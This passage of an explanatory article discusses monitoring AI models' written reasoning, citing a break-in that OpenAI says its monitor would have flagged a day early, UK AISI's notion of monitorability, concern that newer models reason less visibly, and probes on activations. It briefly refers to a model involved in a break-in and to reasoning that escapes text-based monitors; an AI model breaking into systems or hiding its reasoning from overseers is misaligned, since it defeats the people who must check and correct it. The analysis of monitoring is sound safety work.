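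Monitoring the model's written reasoning might have been enough in this case. OpenAI reports that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, had it been running. Henry supports such monitors but argues that they can't replace monitoring the model's internal computations.

It is uncertain how long written reasoning will remain this useful. UK AISI defines a system's monitorability as how well people can tell what it is doing, and whether it functions as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. Its December 2026 primer warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade as AI develops. The main concern about written reasoning, which Lindsey raises, is that more of a model's thinking may take place without appearing in the text. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems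 without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

Error monitors might even work better on a model that does more of its reasoning before it writes anything. A probe on the prompt does poorly when success depends on reasoning that has not happened yet. If more of that reasoning happens earlier, the activations at the end of the prompt may contain more information about whether the model will succeed. This is a guess, and only people with access to the weights of such a model can test it.
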